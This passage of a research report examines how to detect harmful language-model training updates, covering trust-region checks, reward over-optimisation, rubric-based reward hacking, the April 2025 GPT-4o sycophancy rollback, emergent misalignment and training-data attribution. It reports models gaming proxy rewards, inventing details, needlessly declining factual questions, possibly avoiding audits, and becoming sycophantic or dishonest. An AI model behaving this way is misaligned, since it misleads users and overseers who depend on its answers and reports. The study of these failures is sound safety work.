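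PIPO helped most when its correction was weak. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO alone averaged 43.9% in mathematics. Adding PIPO raised this to 44.7% when it ignored negative feedback, 46.1% when it multiplied negative feedback by 0.1, and 44.5% when it used negative feedback at full strength. Wang, Li and colleagues think full-strength correction discourages exploration. Noise is another likely reason, since a full-strength correction would undo many good updates that happened to be followed by an unlucky batch.

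### Predicting where the prediction will fail

MIPU and PIPO have to generate answers before they can evaluate an update. In *EPRO*, published in November, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for a warning sign the training program can compute by itself.

They begin by predicting the generating policy. When a batch starts, both policies' probabilities are known. As training continues, the training policy changes, but nobody can see how the generating policy would change without loading the new weights into the generator. EPRO assumes that it changes in the same proportions:

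predicted probability ∝ old generating probability × (new training probability / old training probability)

Suppose there are two possible tokens. The old generating policy gave the first a probability of 0.4 and the old training policy gave it 0.5. If the new training policy gives it 0.6, the formula predicts that the new generating policy will give it 0.5.

Like any local model, this prediction is exact at the starting point and gets less accurate with distance. Wang, Yang and colleagues took one recorded update, scaled it to different lengths, and loaded the resulting weights into the generator to measure the real probabilities. The typical error was 0.009 at the original length, 0.032 at 8 times that length and 0.068 at 32 times. At the original length, assuming that the generating policy had not changed was slightly more accurate than using the prediction. They attribute this to the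 generator's low-precision weights, most of which do not change in response to a small update. From twice the original length onwards, the prediction was more accurate.

They then tested whether a statistic called Policy Shift could identify the worst predictions. For each position in an answer, Policy Shift measures how unevenly the update has changed the training policy's probabilities across all possible next tokens. It is the standard deviation of the log probability ratios, weighted by each token's old probability. At all three lengths tested, Policy Shift identified the 10% of positions with the largest errors better than PPO's ratio did.

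This is encouraging because Policy Shift can be computed without generating new answers. However, the test followed a single update direction and concerned errors in predicted probabilities. It did not show that Policy Shift can identify updates that lower the success rate.

EPRO uses Policy Shift to weaken risky updates. In most of the experiments, an update that pushed a token's probability farther in the direction it had already moved kept its full strength if Policy Shift was below 0.125, but kept only about 14% of its strength if Policy Shift was 0.25. EPRO had the highest average score on seven mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. On the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing a limit based on PPO's ratio with one based on Policy Shift raised the average score from 33.7% to 36.7%, with the rest of the method unchanged. GRPO's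 runs on the two smallest models deteriorated and ended early.

### Does anyone use ρ itself?

There seems to be no published method that uses ρ to accept or reject updates when training language models. The methods above replace one or both of the quantities that ρ compares:

| Method | What it checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Classical trust region | Realised improvement against predicted improvement | Reject the step or change the radius |
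| Trust Region Masking | Distance between the generating and training policies | Leave out whole answers |
| DPPO | The same distance, token by token | Leave out tokens |
| MIPU | New generating policy against new training policy | Restore the previous version |
| PIPO | New success rate against recent success rates | Reinforce or partly reverse the last update |
| EPRO | How unevenly the token probabilities changed | Weaken the update |

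Noise is a likely reason. Brandner and colleagues raised this objection for controllers, and it applies strongly to language models because each update changes the success rate very little. Suppose an update raises the success rate by 0.001, as predicted, so the true value of ρ is 1. A team measures the success rate before and after the update, using 512 answers each time. If the success rate is near one half, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.03. Dividing by the predicted 0.001 gives ρ a standard error of about 31.

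The ratio does appear in a neighbouring field. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) deals with decisions that change the data used to judge them, as when a lender's scoring rule changes how people apply for loans. Its method tries out a new decision, measures the result, and computes ρ after adding twice the measurement accuracy to the realised improvement, to allow for noise. This makes the method lenient when the predicted improvement is small compared with the noise. If the accuracy and the predicted improvement are both 0.01, for example, a measured result 0.01 worse than before still gives a ratio of 1.

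As with controllers, a team training a language model could avoid much of the noise by computing ρ over a long stretch of updates. The result would come too late for the team to reject any single update, but they could still restore an earlier version of the model.

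## Can an update pass the check and still make things worse?

An update can have a ρ of exactly 1 and still do harm if the same proxy supplies both the prediction and the measurement. An independent measure can reveal the problem. In an invented example, a company trains a language model to answer customers' questions, and an automatic grader scores the answers from 0 to 1. The local model predicts that an update will raise the average score by 0.10, and it does. But when experts grade the answers without seeing the scores, their average grade is 0.05 lower after the update than before.

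| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Proxy, predicted | +0.10 |
| Proxy, measured | +0.10 |
| Independent measure | −0.05 |

The gap on the proxy is zero. To find the problem, the company has to compare the experts' result with the prediction, and that difference has two parts:

independent − predicted = (independent − proxy measured) + (proxy measured − predicted)

Here the total is −0.15, all of it from the first part. A trust-region check measures only the second.

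The subtraction makes sense only if 0.10 means the same amount on both scales, so researchers often rescale the scores to a common unit. A grader that overrates every answer by 0.2 still gets the change right, because the scores before and after the update are both 0.2 too high. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that such a grader also ranks answers perfectly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore ignores the size of the difference between two graders' scores and treats its growth during training as the warning sign.

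### Reward over-optimisation

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Over-optimisation begins when raising the score further stops improving the answers or starts making them worse.

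Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled, then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score as well.

They used two methods of optimisation, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

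- Best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β, and all of the gain has gone by d = α/β. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.2, and the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d (all invented numbers):

| Distance d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Effect on gold of another 0.1 of proxy gain |
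|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | about +0.06 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | about 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | about −0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | about −0.10 |

A local model of the proxy could be perfect in every row, so ρ would be 1 whether more optimisation helps or harms.

The gold score can be predictable too. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. A team with a few independent measurements might therefore estimate where the gold score will peak before reaching that point.

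Noise in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score makes the gain look larger than it is, as in the optimiser's curse, but the gold score still rises. The gold score falls only if the relationship between the two scores changes as the answers change. For example, longer answers might be better up to a point, but a reward model trained only on answers up to that length may keep rewarding length beyond it.

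The gold model was also a proxy, though a better one. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

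### Plateaus, padding and invented facts

More preference data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gold gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only about 0.7. In their experiments, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raised √(log M) by just 40%. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and leave policy training to future work.

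In recent training runs with a KL penalty, true quality has sometimes levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured the share of the proxy gain that gold reward did not match:

capture index = 1 − gold gain / proxy gain

An index of 0 means that the whole proxy gain was real, and an index above 1 means that quality fell, as in the invented case, where it is 1.5. Like ρ, the index is unstable when its denominator is small, so they computed it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 standard deviations. By the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the language model and proxy. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 by step 600, so an early check would have shown little wrong.

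Behaviour can change seriously even when the average gold score stays flat. Neither proxy in these runs could check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and language models trained against it invented details when answering 97% to 100% of questions about things that don't exist. The other rewarded appearing diligent, and language models trained against it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically by explaining how to look the answer up.

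Quality can also fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The approximate KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a limit on how far the policy moved would have had to be very tight to prevent the drop in accuracy.

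A second grader doesn't always help, because both graders may be following the same flawed instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. A grader rewarded each answer for meeting a list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers checked the grader's decisions against those of a panel of three stronger language models.

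With a weak grader on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at the first check and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and the grader's and panel's scores rose together. Comparing those two scores would have suggested that training was going well.

When panel members judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised mistakes. The measure used to check an update therefore has to be independent of both the rubric and the grader.

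### Checking often enough

Over-optimisation can take a while to appear. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in automatic judges. Language models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, so a team that stopped checking after 60 steps would have missed all six. The models never exploited the other two.

Wang, Du and colleagues tested how to use a limited number of gold checks during training. Each audit replaced an answer's proxy score with its gold score and penalised the language model if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They compared frequent audits with small penalties to rare audits with large ones, keeping the average penalty for a given overrating the same. Separate judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 71.4% of the time when 20% of answers were audited, 67.2% when 2%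 were audited and 66.6% without audits. Rare audits probably helped less partly because a very large penalty lets a few answers dominate an update.

They needed separate judges because gold scores used in training are no longer an independent test. They also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that one proxy scored much higher than another did. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which might mean the language model was learning to avoid audits, but the evidence is weak.

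Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader during training. They show the language model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end, even when the panel's had peaked much earlier. However, the signal tracks scores on the rubric, so it would not reveal flaws in the rubric.

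Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh data, much as a derivative-free optimiser rebuilds its local model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced over-optimisation, but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### Why a good proxy stops working

Training on a proxy can make it stop matching people's aims, even if it matched them well at the start. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a traffic simulator where the real aim is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

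A proxy is correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

A three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the definition concrete:

| Answer | Probability at the start | True quality | Proxy score |
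|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation is 0.88 at the start because the bad answer is rare. But the bad answer has the highest proxy score, so a policy that fully optimises the proxy will always give it.

To limit the damage, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each combination of situation and action, square its frequency under the new policy and divide by its frequency under the starting policy. Then add up the results and subtract 1. They prove that

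true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. The true reward is therefore certain to rise if χ² is less than the square of the proxy gain divided by 1 − r². A more reliable proxy allows a larger change. Here is the result for two possible updates, converted back to the original units:

| Update | Proxy gain | χ² | KL divergence | Guaranteed change in quality | Actual change |
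|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace mediocre answers with good ones | +0.069 | 0.98 | 0.68 | at least +0.089 | +0.147 |
| Always give the bad answer | +0.088 | 49 | 3.9 | at least −0.373 | −0.343 |

The two updates have similar proxy gains, but the harmful update's gain is larger. The limit on χ² is 4.1 for the first update and 6.9 for the second, and only the first is within its limit. The KL divergence separates the updates less sharply, since it is about 6 times as large for the harmful update, while χ² is 50 times as large.

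To apply the limit, a team has to estimate r by independently grading some of the starting policy's answers. About 13% of random samples of 100 answers would contain no bad answer. From such a sample, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would allow any change. The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that do things the starting policy never does.

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. They compared a penalty on changes in the policy's actions alone with one that also counts how often the policy reaches each situation. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

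| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Counting situations helped most for insulin, where giving slightly less each time barely changes the actions but can move a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same. These results use the best penalty weight in each case, and finding that weight would normally require the true reward.

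Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with the measured correlation. Their bound can be tighter, and for the harmful update above it equals the actual change of −0.343. But like the original bound, it offers no protection in situations that the starting policy never reaches.

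### A nearly perfect ranking that gets every update wrong

An update can also disappoint when nobody has over-optimised the proxy. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study cheap tests, which they call verifiers, that decide whether to replace one policy with another. Improvement Fidelity is their term for how well gains on the verifier match gains after deployment. They define four measures of failure or success, the first three computed over the updates that a training process actually proposes:

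- Improvement differential error is the average size of the difference between the verifier's gain and the deployment gain.
- Sign consistency is the share of updates for which the two gains have the same sign, leaving out any where either is zero.
- The reversal rate is the share of updates with a positive gain on the verifier that turn out to do harm.
- Selection regret is the best deployment gain available minus the gain of the chosen update. Making no update is always one of the options, with a gain of zero.

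In the invented case, the error is 0.15 and the update is a reversal. If keeping the old version was the best alternative, the regret is 0.05.

A verifier that is very accurate across all policies can still be wrong about every proposed update. To prove this, Wang, Yuan and colleagues use n policies with true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a verifier that scores them all correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. Take n = 100. The policies are worth 0, 1/99, 2/99 and so on, and the two swapped scores are each wrong by 1/99. The average error over all policies is

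2 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.0002

The verifier's ranking is also almost perfect. Its rank correlation with the true order falls short of 1 by only

12 / (100 × 9,999) ≈ 0.000012

Now suppose the training process always proposes replacing the better of the two swapped policies with the worse one. The verifier predicts a gain of about 0.01 every time, but the true result is a loss of about 0.01. The reversal rate is 100%, sign consistency is 0%, and the average error on updates is about 0.02, 100 times the average error on policies.

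Few real training processes would propose only the one bad swap, but optimisers select updates that score well, and an overrated policy is an easy way to get a high score. A team should therefore test its verifier on the updates its own training process proposes, because a random sample of policies may rarely include the mistakes that matter.

Errors affect the decision only if they are large compared with the differences between candidates. If every estimated gain is within 0.02 of the true gain, the regret is at most 0.04, so a candidate that is better than all the others by more than 0.04 will always be chosen.

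### When others react to the update

An update may also change the conditions under which the verifier was right. For example, when a self-driving car changes lanes, the cars around it slow down or move over. Wang, Yuan and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure an update's effect. A direct test keeps the world as it was under the old policy, an actor-level test lets the surroundings respond, and a strategic test also lets other agents change their own policies.

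In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a small deck, 2.5% of the updates that the verifier scored as improvements did harm when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did harm when opponents had eight. A brief trial could have correctly approved nearly all of these updates for the conditions it tested, even though about half would have become harmful as the opponents learned.

Another test compared the candidates that the verifier rated best with those that were best after deployment. It covered 90 decisions, 30 each from Leduc poker, Kuhn poker (an even simpler game) and Melting Pot, a set of simulations with several agents. In 51 of the 90, no candidate was best by both measures.

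### Choosing which updates to test for real

Realistic tests of every candidate may cost too much, so Wang, Yuan and colleagues designed PIVOT-KG to choose which ones to test:

1. Use past updates to learn how far deployment gains usually differ from verifier gains, and how those differences vary together.
2. Score all the new candidates with the verifier and apply the usual correction.
3. For each untested candidate, calculate how much a real test is expected to reduce selection regret, and divide by the cost of the test.
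4. Test the candidate with the highest result, running it and the current policy under matched conditions, then revise the estimates for all the candidates.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest expected gain, or no update if none is expected to help.

For example, suppose three candidates have estimated gains of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and the estimates are typically wrong by 0.03. Testing either of the first two could easily change the choice. Testing the third is almost useless, because its estimate would have to be off by about three times the typical error to change the choice.

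They compared PIVOT-KG with testing candidates picked at random:

| Setting | Real tests | Regret, random testing | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Driving, first experiment | 2 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.005 (−0.009 to 0.020) |
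| Driving, repeat | 2 | 0.025 | 0.026 | −0.001 (−0.014 to 0.015) |
| Driving, redesigned | 4 | 0.044 | 0.006 | 0.038 (0.030 to 0.047) |

The benefit was clear in Leduc poker and the redesigned driving test, tiny in Kuhn poker, and uncertain in the other three. The result in MetaDrive, a second driving simulator, was also unclear. PIVOT-KG did worse than random testing in one secondary Melting Pot test, where the other agents had less time to adapt.

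Noise is a likely reason for the weak results. In 97% of the poker and Melting Pot decisions, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the candidates that mattered most. But by its own estimates, the error in a real test averaged 14 times the difference between the verifier's top two candidates, so a single test often couldn't show which was better. All of this evidence comes from simulations, including the "real" tests, which were only more realistic simulations.

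### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

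The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, the evidence pointed in different directions:

| Check | Result |
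|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of positive results from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

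OpenAI has not published a predicted gain for the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate ρ. But its user trials look at side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had used the same kind of rating as a reward. If the update taught the model to earn approval by agreeing with people, approval would have been expected to rise in the trial, and the rise would have been weak evidence that the answers were better. The offline evaluations were more independent, but they did not cover sycophancy well enough to detect it.

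A direct test for sycophancy could have taken only a few hundred questions. Wang, Du and colleagues, for example, ask a language model factual questions, first neutrally and then with the user suggesting a wrong answer, and count how often it agrees with the suggestion. Suppose the old version agreed with 10% of wrong suggestions and the new one with 20%. With 300 questions for each version, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. This test would miss some forms of sycophancy, such as encouraging an impulsive decision, but questions about personal dilemmas could be scored in a similar way.

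OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. Adding up separately measured effects leaves out interactions between changes, as the surrogate did in the two-room example. Measuring those interactions requires testing the combined update.

Some of the harm may also have needed more time to appear. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might enjoy being agreed with and regret the resulting decision a month later. To measure this, OpenAI could have kept the trial group on the new version for several weeks, asked them about the advice they had followed, and compared their answers with those of a similar group on the old version.

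The expert testers' doubts were the only independent warning before release, but they were vague, and acting on every such doubt would delay many harmless updates. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to consider an extra test phase with volunteers.

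## Can unwanted side effects of training be predicted, so that a surprise counts as a warning?

Predicted and actual effects can be compared only for behaviour that someone has both predicted and measured. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its April 2025 update, so it could not have found a gap even if someone had made a prediction. This seriously limits the method for side effects, because the optimiser's local model does not cover them. Someone has to forecast them separately, and the default forecast, that nothing else will change, can be badly wrong.

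### A side effect found by accident

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was largest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

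According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the researchers found this by chance when Betley, who was using the insecure code for an unrelated experiment, asked the model about its alignment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar, later case in a commercial model, in which a dataset meant to teach business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out after the model's release to have increased dishonesty.

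The rule that narrow harmful data cause broad misbehaviour would not have predicted side effects reliably either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. Harmless data can also produce it. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, describes a model fine-tuned on a dataset of aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to general questions, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, which is similar to some rates reported for malicious data. A useful forecast therefore has to be specific to the model and dataset.

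### Predicting the effect of removing an example

Training-data attribution estimates how adding or removing training examples would change a model's outputs. It uses a local model much like those in trust-region methods, except that the adjustable numbers are weights on the training examples. Each example starts with a weight of 1, and setting its weight to 0 removes it. Let f(w) be some measured output, such as the loss on a test question, after training with weights w. The first-order Taylor model is

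predicted f(w) = f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

where f(1) is the output after training on everything. The slope ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i, so the predicted effect of removing that example is −∂f/∂wᵢ. Retraining without it gives the actual effect.

If the cost has a single lowest point and training reaches it, a formula called the influence function gives the slope without any retraining. For a removed example z, it becomes

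predicted change in test loss = (1/N) × ∇L_test · H⁻¹∇L_z

Here N is the number of examples, H is the Hessian of the cost, and the two gradients are of the loss on the test question and the loss on the removed example. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the example's contribution to the gradient of the cost into the change in parameters that removing it would cause. This change is smaller in directions where the cost curves sharply.

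In the simplest case, the only parameter is an average. Suppose the average of N numbers is 3, and we remove a 6. The predicted change in the average is −3/N and the actual change is −3/(N − 1). With 100 numbers, these are −0.0300 and −0.0303, so ρ is 1.01. With four numbers they are −0.75 and −1, so ρ is 1.33, because removing a quarter of the data is a large step.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

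The formula often disagrees with retraining when the model is a deep network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained network. A network has many good solutions, so a fresh start may lead to a different one.
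- Most implementations add damping, which keeps the predicted parameters close to the current ones.
- People often stop training before the cost reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The straight-line approximation has an error of its own.
- So does the approximate calculation of H⁻¹∇L_z.

The first three parts caused most of the disagreement on every task tested, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates a different effect, roughly how the trained network would change if it had to do without the example while keeping its predictions close to the current ones. The local model was mostly sound, but retraining did not measure the effect it had predicted.

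### How well the best methods agree with retraining

The usual measure of agreement is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers remove a random fraction of the training data, retrain, and record the loss on a test question. They repeat this for many random subsets, use the local model to predict each loss, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, but the gaps between predicted and actual losses can still be large. Predicted changes a tenth of the right size would also score 1, with a ρ of 10.

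Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, get much closer to retraining by calculating the slopes exactly, working backwards through every step of the training run. They also fix random choices such as the order of the examples, so that two runs can differ only because of their data. These are the scores when they removed 1% of the training data:

| Trained model | MAGIC | Best earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
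| Small image classifier | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in size, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the fraction of data removed rose to 20%, as expected of a first-order Taylor model.

Predicting one quantity with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so forecasting 20 behaviours would take as much as 60 to 100 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many quantities at once. But MAGIC needs a completed training run to work backwards through, so it is better suited to finding the data behind a known side effect than to predicting a dataset's side effects before anyone has trained on it.

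### Persona vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in these activations that track traits such as sycophancy. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it. The difference between the activations in the two cases is the persona vector, v. The projection of a text's activations, a, onto this vector is v·a, and it is higher when the text shows more of the trait.

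To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compared its answers with those the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = average of v·(a_training − a_own)

Suppose the training answers have an average projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.0. The difference of 2.0 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. If its own answers already averaged 2.9, training on the same data would probably change its sycophancy little.

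Chen, Arditi and colleagues also found that how far fine-tuning shifted a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait afterwards. The shift can only be measured after training, so the correlation is better evidence that the vector tracks the trait than that side effects can be predicted before training.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that the projection difference is a simplified influence function. They start with a training example's influence on the trait, measured with v·a instead of the test loss. They then ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, and assume that a change in activations on the training text carries over unchanged to the test text. Finally, they replace the gradient of the loss with the difference between the two sets of activations. These simplifications made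 the calculation about eight times as fast on 1,000 examples.

They checked the rankings by retraining. Half of each dataset was harmless and half contained flaws such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Training on only the worst 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. But projection methods were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the simplest version sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. The assumption that changes carry over from training text to test text is least plausible for mathematics, because arithmetic looks nothing like the questions that test for evil.

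### Same projection, different harm

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on false but harmless-looking answers. When the training data were mathematics problems, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The datasets' projections onto the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose, so in this experiment the vectors gave a warning before training.

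They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, using two datasets for each event. To generate the first, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. To generate the second, they gave that model a detailed story in which the false version was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The vectors detected the falsehood, but the two datasets had similar projections on every vector, so the projections didn't predict which would cause more misalignment. Two content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset, although they flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

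The original model's probabilities were more informative. In each of four subjects, the lower the probability it gave the training answers compared with the correct ones, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlations were above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another, but they rest on very few points because each subject had only five levels of wrongness.

Persona vectors have two further limits as a source of forecasts. Somebody has to choose the traits, so a trait that nobody thought of gets no forecast. And before a team could compare predicted and actual effects, it would have to convert a projection of 2.0 into a predicted change, such as a rise in sycophancy of 6 percentage points. That would require fitting the relationship between projections and measured changes in earlier fine-tuning runs.

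### Predicting emergent misalignment in hindsight

Researchers can now predict part of the pattern that surprised Betley and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts in the model before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report the best layer in each case, which makes the result look somewhat stronger, but the pattern held across many layers.

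In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from before fine-tuning could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. They had to fit their formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so nobody could have used it before training. Both results concern which prompts will produce the worst answers, so Betley could not have used either to predict whether the insecure code was dangerous to train on.

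In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmful and some harmless, and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour rose by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. Given the dataset, the model and the kind of misbehaviour, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of such a rise. The 426 test cases used stronger models than those used to build the forecaster, and different datasets.

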